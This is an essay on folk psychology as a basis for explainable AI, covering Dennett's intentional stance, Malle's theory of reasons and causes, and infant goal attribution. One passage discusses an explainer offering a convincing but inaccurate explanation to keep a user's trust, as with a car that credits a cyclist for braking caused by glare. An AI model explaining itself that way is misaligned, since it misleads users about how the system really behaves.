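# Folk psychology as a basis for explaining machines: do beliefs and goals suit human understanding?

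## What folk psychology is, and what it would mean to explain a machine with it

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and traits. We say that a man takes an umbrella because he thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, or that a colleague snaps at everyone because she is in a bad mood. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs and actions of AI systems understandable to people. Some of its researchers have proposed that autonomous machines should generate explanations of their actions in the same everyday terms.

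Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard and its passenger asks why. One answer is that the car wanted to avoid a cyclist it had seen. Another is that its software's estimate of collision risk rose above the threshold for braking. Both can be correct. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, call an explanation teleological if it cites a purpose or goal, like the first answer, and mechanistic if it cites prior events and conditions, like the second. They observe that explainable-AI systems usually produce mechanistic explanations, while people often explain complex systems in terms of goals and beliefs.

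### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists commonsense psychology and belief-desire psychology among the names for folk psychology, and notes that some names are narrower than others. An earlier revision of the encyclopedia's entry counted at least three senses of "folk psychology", including a set of capacities, such as predicting and explaining behaviour, and a theory in the brain that supposedly underpins those capacities. Only the capacities matter for the passenger in the car, because she can make sense of "it wanted to avoid the cyclist" whether or not her brain holds a theory of minds.

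Folk psychology explains behaviour mainly through beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines both without mentioning feeling or consciousness, so the definitions can apply to a machine. A belief represents what things are like, and a desire represents a state of things to bring about, or ranks several such states. An intention is what an agent has settled on doing. A desire alone is not an intention, since people desire many things they never try to get. In the car's case, the belief would be that a cyclist is ahead, the desire that there be no collision, and the intention to brake.

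An explanation can use these notions without naming them. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) classifies the explanations people expect from robots, and calls a desire "unmarked" when the explanation states it without a word such as "want" or "need". So "It braked to avoid the cyclist" is also folk psychology, even though it sounds more neutral.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws together what philosophers and psychologists have found out about explanation. Miller distinguishes the explainer, who gives the explanation, the explainee, who receives it, and the explanandum, which is what needs explaining. He uses the word "explanation" for the mental work of finding causes and selecting a few of them, for the answer that results, and for the social process of conveying that answer to someone. In his view, a program that extracts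 and displays a chain of causes has attributed causes but has not yet explained anything, and most lay users could not turn the display into an explanation themselves. A printout of the car's risk estimates would be an example. The same printout might be all the explanation an engineer needs, because she is a different explainee with the same explanandum.

The word "why" is also ambiguous, a point Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Physics explains how planets came to be spherical, but ball bearings are spherical for a purpose, because their designers wanted them to roll. The passenger's question about the braking could mean either, and she probably has not decided which.

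### Dennett's chess computer

The idea that we can sensibly treat a machine as having beliefs and desires is much older than current work on explainable AI. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person playing against a chess computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle this would work: one could trace the input energies through the circuitry until a piece of type struck the paper and printed the move. In practice there are far too many variables. People take the physical stance towards computers mainly when something simple has gone wrong, such as when they predict that a machine won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

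The design stance explains a machine by what its parts are for, regardless of what it is made of. Anyone who knows the program can work out the machine's reply to any move by following the instructions, so long as nothing malfunctions. The answer about the car's threshold is an explanation of this kind, because it describes a component's job and doesn't mention voltages.

The intentional stance adds the assumption that the machine is rational. The player works out the best move given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, and its information about the board, then predicts that the machine will make that move. Dennett writes that it is then a small step to calling the information the machine's beliefs and the goals its desires.

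He recommended the third stance for a practical reason. By 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, and an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine much like an intelligent human player. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, apply the argument to robots that have to cope with traffic and other everyday situations. They argue that when the design is too complicated to reason from, people will often have no alternative to this stance.

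Explaining a machine this way does not commit anyone to a view about machine minds. Dennett's definition requires only that one can explain and predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he points out that the predictions are the same if one speaks of an "information-store" instead of beliefs. A person can also switch stances at will, taking the intentional stance when competing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Thellman and colleagues make a similar point with Donald Duck, whose viewers understand that he is angry about his pancakes without believing that he exists. Whether some machines have beliefs in a stronger sense is still disputed, and taking the intentional stance does not settle the question.

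Dennett calls predictions of this sort precarious. They fail when the observer misjudges what the machine has information about, when several moves are equally good, or when the observer plays worse chess than the machine and cannot find the best move. A failed prediction rarely discredits the method. Dennett notes that when a person does something unexpected, others first revise their idea of what he knew or wanted, and only later question his rationality. If the car had passed the cyclist without slowing, the passenger would likely have said that it hadn't seen him. Such an explanation is sometimes right, but one can be found for almost anything the car does, so the fact that it fits after the event is weak evidence that it is true.

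The car's situation also differs from that of Dennett's chess player, who is trying to predict an opponent whose workings he cannot use. An explanation of something that has already happened can draw on records, although philosophers who regard folk psychology as a theory have usually assumed that prediction and explanation are symmetrical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The car's software can log the risk estimate and the threshold. So "no other stance is practicable" may hold for the passenger, but not in the same way for whoever builds the explanation. The case for having the car talk about goals and beliefs therefore has to rest largely on what suits the listener.

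### Labelling a spider and taking a detour

Not every AI system calls for a folk-psychological explanation. Miller's running example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled image J "spider" rather than "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. Neither answer cites a goal, and both seem complete without one. The program mentions its purpose only after the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, when it replies that its function is only to classify arthropods. The designers fixed that purpose in advance, so the program never had to choose between it and another.

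Agents that act over time raise different questions. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) discusses systems that pursue complex objectives and make, carry out and revise plans. A passenger may want to know why a self-driving car took an unfamiliar turn, or a commander may ask a military robot to justify dropping a high-priority goal in favour of another. With the same map and sensor readings, a car bound for the airport and one bound for the hospital may turn in different directions, so an explanation of the turn has to include the destination. It may also have to include a road closure the car had registered. The destination fits easily into folk psychology as a desire, and the registered closure as a belief.

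Langley and colleagues wrote that such an agent should be able to say which alternatives it considered while planning and why it rejected them, report what it did in more or less detail, and explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It should present all this "in terms of beliefs, goals, and activities that people find familiar", though its internal format could be quite different. In 2017 they knew of no system that met all these requirements. Most algorithmic research in explainable AI has dealt with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, as Miller's spider-sorter does. The belief-and-goal proposal was aimed mainly at systems that make decisions on their own, which, Gyevnar and colleagues write, have received considerably less attention.

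The line between systems that are usefully explained by goals and those that aren't is not perfectly clean, since a single car can contain both. An emergency brake that fires whenever a number passes a threshold is close to a classifier wired to a pedal, and saying what it wanted adds little to the explanation. A goal helps much more in explaining a detour, where the car's software has compared several routes to the same place.

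### The proposal of 2017

Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle stated the proposal in 2017, in *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*. They argued that people will treat most autonomous systems as intentional agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human action. They took those terms from Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour, in which an agent's reasons for acting are central.

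The title combines two claims that need different kinds of support. "How people explain action", once extended to machines, is an empirical premise that researchers can test by showing people a robot or a car and recording what they say about it and what they expect it to say. "Should too" is a recommendation to designers, and it follows from the premise only if machines ought to give people the sort of explanation they expect.

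That addition is often reasonable. Miller argues that the experts who understand a decision-making model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation helps a lay person, and he complains that explainable AI has mostly relied on those experts' intuitions. Studying how ordinary people explain things is an obvious corrective. But Miller claims only that human explanation is a good place to start the analysis, which is a weaker claim than that machines should copy it.

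Either claim could be wrong without the other being wrong. People might expect a machine to explain itself in terms of beliefs and desires even when no such explanation is true, so the recommendation could be bad even though the premise is true. Or they might regard a car as a mere mechanism and still understand its route better once it told them its goals, in which case the design advice would be sound despite the false premise. The word "most" also has to cover delivery robots, cars and trading programs, and a finding about a humanoid robot in a kitchen does not automatically apply to any of them.

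### Four questions about one explanation

Arguments about the proposal go wrong most often, it seems, by running together four questions about an explanation:

1. Is it natural? Would people come up with it themselves, or expect it, on seeing the machine act?
2. Do people like it? Do they rate it as good, satisfying or trustworthy?
3. Does it help? Can people who have received it predict the machine better, or catch a mistake they would otherwise have missed?
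4. Is it accurate? Did the things it cites actually produce the behaviour? Researchers call this faithfulness, or fidelity.

Evidence about which explanations people give or prefer can easily be mistaken for evidence that those explanations help them predict a machine's behaviour. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people explain the behaviour of vehicles in 14 driving scenarios and another 382 rate the explanations. The more teleological the raters found an explanation, the better they tended to think it was. These results are evidence about what people produce and like, but they don't show that the raters could have predicted the vehicle's next move. Langley and colleagues had proposed measuring people's ability to predict an agent's later behaviour as well as their ratings of clarity and trust. Commercial designers may also have good reason to care about how users feel. An interview about Waymo's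 robotaxis, Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, describes screens that reassure riders that the car is making sound decisions by turning its data into updates closer to how people process the world, but a reassured rider may still not know what the car will do next.

The braking car shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the software never registered the cyclist, and glare from a metal sign pushed the risk estimate over the threshold. The passenger would still think first of "It wanted to avoid the cyclist", and would quite possibly prefer to hear it. But that explanation is false, and it is worse for her than no explanation, because she will now count on the car to brake for the next cyclist.

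Suppose instead that the cyclist did set off the braking, and the car displays a message that its risk estimate reached 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80. The message is accurate and a developer could use it, but the passenger does not know what feeds the estimate, so she is no better at guessing what the car will do at the next junction. If the message had said that the car wanted to keep her safe, she might well have been pleased, and the statement would be hard to call false if the software does give weight to safety. But she would have learned nothing from it, because it fits braking, swerving and standing still equally well.

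Some explanations are harder to judge. "The car keeps its distance from cyclists because it thinks they may swerve" could let a passenger predict the car's behavior correctly for months. Yet the software may contain nothing that represents swerving, only habits learned from recordings of human drivers who kept their distance. The explanation helps the passenger, but whether it is accurate depends partly on what counts as thinking.

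An explainer may also have reasons to prefer an inaccurate answer. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which means giving reasons why a decision was good and need not include how the system reached it. He adds that when the purpose is to win a person's trust, it may sometimes be better to offer a less likely explanation that the person finds more convincing, though he acknowledges that the explainer and the explainee then have different goals. In the metal sign example, the story about the cyclist would keep the passenger's trust but leave her mistaken about the car.

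## How people explain what other people do

De Graaf and Malle's advice is based on a theory of how people explain one another's behaviour. Bertram Malle, a social psychologist, developed it from the 1990s onwards, largely by collecting explanations that people gave in their own words and sorting them into kinds. He concluded that people explain behaviour in several distinct ways, and that which one they use depends first on whether they think the person acted on purpose.

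### Doing something on purpose

Malle (1997) reports in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* that people count an action as intentional if five conditions hold. Suppose Maria normally cycles to work across a bridge, but one morning she takes the longer river road. To have taken it intentionally, she has to want some outcome, such as getting to work, and believe that the river road will lead to it. She also has to intend to take that road, have the skill to ride it, and be aware of what she is doing. If she was daydreaming and missed the turn for the bridge, she took the river road unintentionally.

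Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe arrived at this list by experiment. In one study, participants judged whether 20 briefly described behaviours were intentional, and they agreed almost perfectly. Giving them a definition of "intentional" made no difference to their agreement, so they evidently had the concept already. Another group wrote their own definitions and reliably mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness.

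Skill emerged as a condition for acting intentionally only when the researchers asked participants to judge a man who flips a penny and gets heads. Participants would say that he intended to get heads, but they wanted evidence that he had learned to control a coin before saying that he got heads intentionally. Malle thinks this distinction matters for credit and blame, which depend on how someone performed as well as on what he had in mind beforehand.

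People presumably don't check all five conditions every time they watch someone move. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, accepts that they often rely on cues and rules of thumb, but claims that the five conditions set the boundaries of the concept and that people fall back on them to settle disputes.

### One detour, six explanations

Maria's colleagues, wondering why she took the river road, could give any of these answers:

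| Kind of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Cause | She was daydreaming and missed the turn. |
| Reason (a desire) | She wanted to be on time. |
| Reason (a belief) | She thought the bridge was closed. |
| Reason (a valuing) | She likes riding by the water. |
| Causal history of reasons | She never takes chances. |
| Enabling factor | She had left home early enough for the longer ride. |

The answer about daydreaming implies that she didn't choose the road. It gives only a cause, as an explanation of a burst pipe would, and people give this kind of explanation for whatever they take to be unintentional. All the other answers imply that she took the road on purpose.

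A cause can be a mental state, which makes it easy to confuse with a reason. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, illustrate this with a student called Anne. If Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, her wish was her reason for studying. If she was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well, the wish merely caused the nervousness, since she did not choose to be nervous. The clause after "because" is the same in both sentences, so mentioning a desire is not enough to make a sentence a reason explanation.

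On this theory, a reason is something the agent acted in light of. People who offer a reason assume subjectivity, meaning that the agent was aware of the reason and acted on it, whether or not it was true. They also assume rationality, meaning that the action was sensible given what the agent wanted and believed. The explanation follows a short practical argument. For example, Maria wanted to be at work on time and believed that the river road would get her there, so she formed the intention to take it. Malle notes that ordinary people are less strict about this argument than philosophers and require only that the action be reasonable for someone with those beliefs and desires.

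The colleague who says "She never takes chances" is instead describing something in Maria's background that led her to have the reasons she had. He isn't claiming that she thought, "I never take chances, so I had better go by the river." A causal history need not be rational, and she need not know about it. Malle found that only about 20 per cent of causal history explanations cite traits. Others cite things such as childhood, culture, past behaviour, bodily states and the immediate situation.

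Someone who gives the answer about leaving early assumes that she meant to go that way and explains how she managed it. Malle's own example of an enabling factor is a basketball player who hit her free throws because she had practised all week. The practice helped her score but was not her motive for wanting to.

To test whether people divide behaviour up like this, Malle had one group of students judge how intentional 20 behaviours were and a second group explain the same behaviours. Four coders sorted the explanations without much disagreement. The first group's ratings strongly predicted whether the second group would give causes or reasons, with a correlation of 0.93. He then tested whether the type of explanation affects how intentional an action seems, using actions that could be intentional or unintentional, such as "Vince interrupted his mother". Participants judged the interruption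 intentional when they read a reason for it and unintentional when they read a cause.

A correlation of 0.93 is extremely high for social psychology, probably because doing something for a reason is, by definition, nearly the same as doing it on purpose. The result is therefore good evidence that people respect the distinction when they talk, but much weaker evidence about how they work out which reason to give.

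### From a puzzle to an answer

People never explain most of what others do, because they don't wonder about it. Malle and Knobe proposed that a person asks why something happened only if she is aware of it, doesn't already understand it, and has some use for an explanation. These conditions imply that people will be curious about different things in themselves and in others. They usually think they know the reasons for their own deliberate actions, so they wonder instead about their moods, slips and stray thoughts. They wonder about other people's deliberate actions because those are visible and consequential.

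Malle and Knobe found roughly this pattern in students' daily thought records and three twentieth-century novels. Of the behaviours people wondered about, 73 per cent of their own were unintentional, while 67 per cent of other people's were intentional. In conversation, 62 per cent of the behaviours people explained were intentional, regardless of who had performed them. The difference disappears because people who explain their own behaviour in conversation are responding to what someone else wonders about.

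Once someone has a question, she decides whether the behaviour was intentional. If it wasn't, she looks for a cause and perhaps for a mechanism connecting the cause to the behaviour. If it was, she doesn't need to look for a mechanism, because folk psychology always uses the same one, in which reasons lead to an intention and the intention leads to the action. She only has to find beliefs and desires that the agent held at the time and that made the action sensible. If she is talking to somebody, the beliefs and desires she mentions should also be informative to him. She can infer them from the action itself, the context, local custom and what she knows of the agent, or she can imagine herself in the agent's place. Malle called these constraints on a theory of the mental process, and did not claim to have described the process itself.

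People usually explain intentional actions by giving reasons. Malle puts reasons at about 80 per cent of explanations, with causal histories and enabling factors making up the rest. The wording of the question is one thing that leads people to give these other explanations. An enabling factor is a natural answer to "how did she manage that?" but a poor one to "what did she do that for?"

People's explanations also depend on what they hope to achieve. A man who hits his opponent while playing racquetball tends to say "I didn't see you", a cause that presents the blow as an accident. He may be lying, or he may have persuaded himself. Malle found that people who want to look rational give more reasons, especially beliefs, because a belief shows the thinking that links what they wanted to what they did.

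Listeners generally treat the agent as the authority on why she acted, but they can still question self-serving reasons. Malle imagines Anne telling Ben, who has found her in the kitchen, that she went there to get water for his plants. Ben can ask since when she has cared about his plants, point out that they aren't dry, or remark that it is four in the morning. With each objection, Ben checks her reason against what he knows about her, the situation or how people normally behave. But a false reason can also be consistent with what he knows, and people can be sincerely wrong about why they acted.

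### "Because it was closed"

Malle and colleagues treat "Maria took the river road because she thought the bridge was closed" and "Maria took the river road because the bridge was closed" as the same hypothesis about Maria. Both sentences give her belief as the reason, but the shorter one leaves out the verb that marks it as a belief.

A speaker who leaves out "she thought" appears to share the belief. Including the phrase distances him from it, and his listener will probably gather that the bridge was open. Malle tested this with a story in which Cliff asks Jerry at a party why Jerry's girlfriend refused dessert. Some students read the answer "She thinks she's been gaining weight" and others read "She's been gaining weight". They then rated how happy Jerry was with her weight. The average rating was 5.4 when he said "she thinks" and 2.6 when he didn't. Desires don't seem to work this way,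 at least in English, where "to be on time" and "because she wanted to be on time" are equally neutral.

The shorter sentence is still about Maria's mind, although it sounds as if it were only about a bridge. Malle and colleagues show this by denying that the agent knew the stated fact. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, but that she had no idea he had helped. In the same way, if Maria hadn't heard that the bridge was closed, the closure was not her reason, and "because the bridge was closed" would be a false explanation even if the bridge was closed.

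### Actors and observers

Before Malle, most social psychologists used attribution theory to account for how people explain behaviour. The theory sorts explanations by whether they locate the cause in the person or in the situation. In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett made its best-known prediction, that people attribute their own actions to the situation and other people's actions to stable dispositions. For example, I might blame the traffic when I am late, but think you are late because you are disorganised. Textbooks presented this as firmly established.

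Malle and colleagues object that the division between person and situation groups different kinds of explanation together. If a woman yelled at someone "because he broke the window" and, on another day, "because it was so hot outside", both explanations cite the situation. But the broken window was her reason for yelling, while the heat was part of the background that made her irritable. Their own theory predicts three other differences between people explaining their own actions and observers. People explaining their own actions should give more reasons and fewer causal histories (background factors such as the heat), cite more beliefs and fewer desires, and more often leave out "I thought" when they cite a belief.

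They tested both sets of predictions on the same explanations, which coders classified using each theory's terms. In one study, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried to explain their own behaviour and the last time they had tried to explain someone else's. For each intentional action, actors gave on average 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories, while observers gave 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories. People may choose different kinds of behaviour to explain in themselves than in others, so a second study fixed the behaviours in advance, including telling a lie and giving to charity. A third used unprompted explanations from recorded conversations. The three predicted differences appeared in every study.

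Malle and colleagues pooled nine studies from their laboratory, with over 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations, and estimated the size of each difference between actors and observers in standard deviations. It was 0.69 for reasons versus causal histories, 0.40 for beliefs versus desires, and 0.45 for leaving out "I thought". The traditional differences were 0.03 for person versus situation and 0.09 for traits versus everything else about the person, neither distinguishable from zero. Malle had already found much the same in a review of 173 published studies of the traditional hypothesis. Individual studies sometimes supported it. Observers in the recorded conversations cited many more traits than actors did, but in some of the other studies actors cited more.

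Observers seem to give fewer reasons because they normally don't bother to construct them, even though they often could. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, since close friends gave no more reasons, relative to causal histories, than strangers did. In a small experiment, students listened to a stranger telling a story about himself or herself and then explained what the stranger had done. They averaged 1.04 reasons per action, against 1.79 from the storytellers. Other students, who were told to make the stranger look good, averaged 1.81, though they knew no more about the person. However, each condition had only 14 or 15 pairs, and the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

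Observers need more knowledge to identify a person's beliefs than her desires. They can often guess what she wanted from what she did, because desires are fairly standard within a culture, but her beliefs about the particular circumstances are harder to guess. In another study, students described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained what that person had done. Strangers who had heard a recording then explained the same actions. The students gave more beliefs than desires (0.98 versus 0.60 per action), while the strangers gave more desires than beliefs (0.78 versus 0.60). For example, one woman had said that she would be staying two nights. The student who knew her explained that she thought it would be more convenient, since she had plans with a friend on Saturday morning. The stranger explained that she was just letting him know.

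This is fairly convincing evidence against the traditional account, which failed a fair test. It is somewhat weaker support for Malle's own theory. One laboratory ran all nine studies, its coders used a scheme Malle had devised, and the participants were all North American. Malle and colleagues suggest that people in more collectivist cultures might explain the behaviour of their own group's members as they explain their own. The proportions also vary a good deal with the method. Observers in the first study gave more causal histories than reasons, which is hard to reconcile with a general default of 80 per cent reasons.

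Matthew O'Laughlin and Malle found in 2002 that people only partly apply to groups the framework they use for individuals, a question Malle takes up again in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*. People gave more causal histories for groups than for individuals, mainly when the "group" was a collection of people who had each acted separately. If a thousand commuters take the river road on the same morning, each may have a different reason, so it is easier to cite something they have in common. When a committee has deliberated together, people explain its actions mostly by reasons, as they would a single person's. Because of these differences, Malle and colleagues left out the 2 per cent of behaviours that groups had performed when they analysed their recorded conversations.

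### Leaving most of the causes out

Maria's detour had countless causes: someone built the river road, her tyres held air, she has a job, and she learned to ride a bicycle. A colleague explaining the detour would leave these out. Miller, who reviewed over 250 publications, considers this selectiveness one of the most important things for AI researchers to know about human explanation. People hardly ever want the complete cause of an event, only one or two causes. They are good at picking these, although their choices are biased.

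Why-questions are contrastive, which partly guides the choice of explanation. Someone who asks why Maria took the river road usually has an alternative in mind, which Miller calls the foil. If the foil is taking the bridge, a good answer is that she thought the bridge was closed. That answer doesn't help someone who wonders why she cycled rather than taking the bus. He would want to hear that she needed the exercise. A third person may be asking why she went to work at all on a public holiday. All three could use the same words, so the listener has to work out the foil from the circumstances or ask.

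People also favour abnormal causes. The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that, of all the conditions necessary for an event, people pick out the one that departs from the normal course of things. Maria could not have taken the river road if it didn't exist, but it is there every day. The closure is new, so people call it the reason. What counts as normal depends on who is asking. A visitor who has never heard of the river road might find its existence more informative.

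An explainer also leaves out what the listener knows. According to Malle, this is possible because reasons are so closely connected. If Maria says only that the bridge was closed, her listener can infer that she wanted to get to work and believed the river road goes there. In experiments published in 1998, Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues found that people tend to cite desires rather than beliefs, and to leave a belief unstated when it is already clear to the listener. They also found that an explanation stops making sense to people if the beliefs, desires and intentions in it contradict one another, as one would expect if listeners fill in the gaps by reasoning.

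Slugoski and colleagues showed in 1993 that people readily adjust their explanations to what a listener already knows. Their participants all read the same report about a youth who had assaulted someone in a fight at school, and then explained the assault to another person. They talked more about the circumstances of the fight if the listener already knew about the youth's character, and more about the youth if the listener already knew the circumstances.

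Hilton attributed all this to the ordinary rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect contributions to be true, relevant, clear, and as informative as needed but no more. An explanation that breaks these rules misleads or annoys listeners even if every word is correct. If Maria's colleague said that she took the river road because she thought the bridge was closed and because she can ride a bicycle, his listeners would wonder whether her ability to ride had been in doubt.

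Miller adds that statistics are usually a poor substitute for causes. "Most people on her street go by the river" is an unsatisfying explanation of Maria's route unless somebody can say why they go that way, even though it may be true and may predict what she will do tomorrow.

### Norms and the chairman

People are especially likely to ask why someone did something when it broke a norm. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) argue that people notice the breach, and may feel bad about it, before they know why it happened or who was responsible. Finding out why is part of deciding whether to blame someone. If the act was intentional, people may judge that the agent's reasons justify it or count against him. If it was unintentional, Malle explains, they ask whether he could have prevented it and whether he had a duty to.

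On this view, people first decide whether an act was intentional and then judge it morally. An experiment Knobe published in 2003 suggests that moral judgements also influence judgements of intention. He gave people in a New York park a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants only to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of those who read this version, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent of them said he had helped the environment intentionally.

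The chairman's state of mind is the same in both stories. He knows about the side effect, doesn't want it, and goes ahead for the money. If a desire for the outcome is one of the five conditions of intentional action, then most people should have answered no both times. The asymmetry extends to organisations. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports experiments in which people's willingness to ascribe an intention to a group depended on whether the side effect of the group's action was good or bad.

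Malle cites Knobe's result as an example of people relying on cues instead of going through the five conditions. That could be right, since a bad outcome is a decent cue that someone ought to have cared, and people may conclude from it that he acted on purpose. But Malle also maintains that the five conditions settle disputes about whether an act was intentional, and by those conditions four-fifths of the people whose concept they are supposed to describe would be wrong about the chairman. It seems fairer to say that the conditions describe the concept well for ordinary goal-directed actions like Maria's, and less well for known side effects that someone might be blamed for.

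### Do people really think so much about minds?

The most basic objection to Malle is that he exaggerates the importance of beliefs and desires. In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), the philosopher Kristin Andrews defends a pluralistic view of folk psychology, arguing that people understand one another in many ways, including through traits, stereotypes, social roles, norms, and past behavior. For example, a diner expects the waiter to bring the bill because that is what waiters do, and doesn't need a theory about what the waiter believes. On her view, people turn to beliefs and desires mainly to make sense of unexpected behavior.

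In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?* describes a story in which a man returns some money in front of onlookers. People usually explain such stories by the man's traits, such as honesty, and seldom suppose that anyone would have done the same with a crowd watching. *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) presents a rival to Malle's theory, with seven categories of behaviour and explanation, including goals, dispositions, intentional actions and temporary states such as emotions. It keeps Malle's idea that different types of behaviour call for different explanations but leaves out his special account of reasons and their histories.

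Malle would probably answer that stable traits made up only 5 per cent of the explanations people gave in the studies he ran with Knobe and Nelson. The agent's reasons made up 44 per cent, and mental states in the role of causes or causal histories another 23 per cent. Malle and colleagues conclude that people are "not dispositionists but mentalists". They would add that traits look more popular when psychologists ask for ratings, because a participant who has to rate the importance of "the person" and "the situation" cannot mention a reason. Malle (2003), in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations*, also points out that psychologists have used the word "attribution" both for inferring a trait from someone's behaviour and for explaining the behaviour. A reader may well conclude from the story that the man is honest without thinking that his honesty fully explains why he gave the money back.

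Malle could also reply that his theory already has a place for most of what the pluralists mention. His examples of causal histories include "that's the cultural norm there" and "she is lazy". As for the waiter, Malle argues that people have to see movements as an agent's actions before they can recognise a familiar routine in them. In his example, a customer takes out his wallet in front of a cashier. Without some concept of an agent who acts on purpose, an onlooker would see only a large object doing something with a small one.

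The counting argument has a weakness, though, because the coders counted sentences like "because the bridge was closed" as beliefs. Such sentences are very common. In the recorded conversations, even observers left out "she thought" more often than they included it. A pluralist could reasonably say that these speakers were talking about the bridge, not about a belief. Malle would reply that the explanation fails if Maria didn't know about the closure. That is true, but it shows only that the sentence presupposes a belief, not that the speaker was thinking about one. Malle and colleagues themselves say that actors normally think "the plants are dry" and not "I believe the plants are dry", which implies that many of the beliefs in the count come from speakers who had only the facts in mind.

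More importantly, Malle studied answers to why-questions, and by his own analysis people ask why only about what they don't already understand. Some of his studies specifically asked for actions that someone had found surprising or puzzling. These are the cases in which Andrews, too, expects people to talk about beliefs and desires. The thousands of explanations he collected are therefore little evidence of how people deal with waiters, bus drivers and colleagues who are doing the usual thing, or of how they predict what someone will do next. In their *Supplementary Material* (2007), Malle and colleagues raise the possibility that observers are mostly interested in prediction and look for general information about a person, while actors want others to understand what they did. An observer who wants to predict what Maria will do might do better to learn that she never takes chances than to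 learn what she believed about the bridge one morning.

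## Why goals and beliefs come easily to people

Maria's colleagues could draw on a lifetime among people when they suggested reasons for her detour. But people explain the movements of cardboard triangles in much the same way, and infants seem to do part of this before they can talk. Perhaps humans have a folk psychology, inborn or acquired early, and apply it to anything that moves in the right way. Or perhaps goals are just a short way of describing complicated behaviour, which a sensible observer would use with or without a theory of minds. In either case, people would readily attribute goals to all sorts of things, so their readiness alone can't show which idea is right.

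### The bullying triangle

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. Everyone else described living beings, usually people, but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

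The researchers told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as people, so the human terms in their answers prove little. But the women's answers often agreed. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar, and 33 wrote that the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. They agreed much less about why the triangles fought. Half of them saw two men fighting over a woman, while one saw an angry mother punishing her children for coming home late. A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards, and their stories varied far more. All but two of them also wrote about human actions, although the questions encouraged this by asking what kind of person each shape was.

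Heider and Simmel composed the film as a series of scenes, including a fight and a chase, so it can't show how people describe movement in general. They used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the scenes, because a purely geometrical description "would be too complicated and too difficult to understand". They knew the shapes were cardboard, but they described what the shapes were trying to do because it was easier to follow.

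### Infants and the jumping ball

Infants, unlike undergraduates, haven't seen films about jealous men, so they are a better test of whether people need such experience to see a goal in a moving shape. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported an experiment in which infants watched a computer animation. A small circle repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. After the infants had seen this many times, the researchers removed the rectangle. The small circle then sometimes jumped as before and sometimes went straight to the large circle.

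Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. They looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, although the straight path was new and should have held their attention if they had learned only how the circle moves. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports this result for both nine-month-olds and twelve-month-olds. He also describes a control in which the obstacle stood behind the circle from the start, so the jump never served a purpose. Infants who watched that version did not look longer at the jump afterwards.

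Infants can apparently also work out a goal they never see an agent reach. In another of Csibra's animations, a small ball slips through a narrow gap, and a bigger ball following it has to go round. The film ends before the big ball catches up. When the researchers widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still went the long way round.

Looking time is an indirect measure, so it helps that one experiment Csibra reviews used imitation instead. Most 14-month-olds who watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead later did the same. When the adult's hands were busy holding a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority copied her. The infants, whose own hands were free, seem to have understood that she used her head only because she had to.

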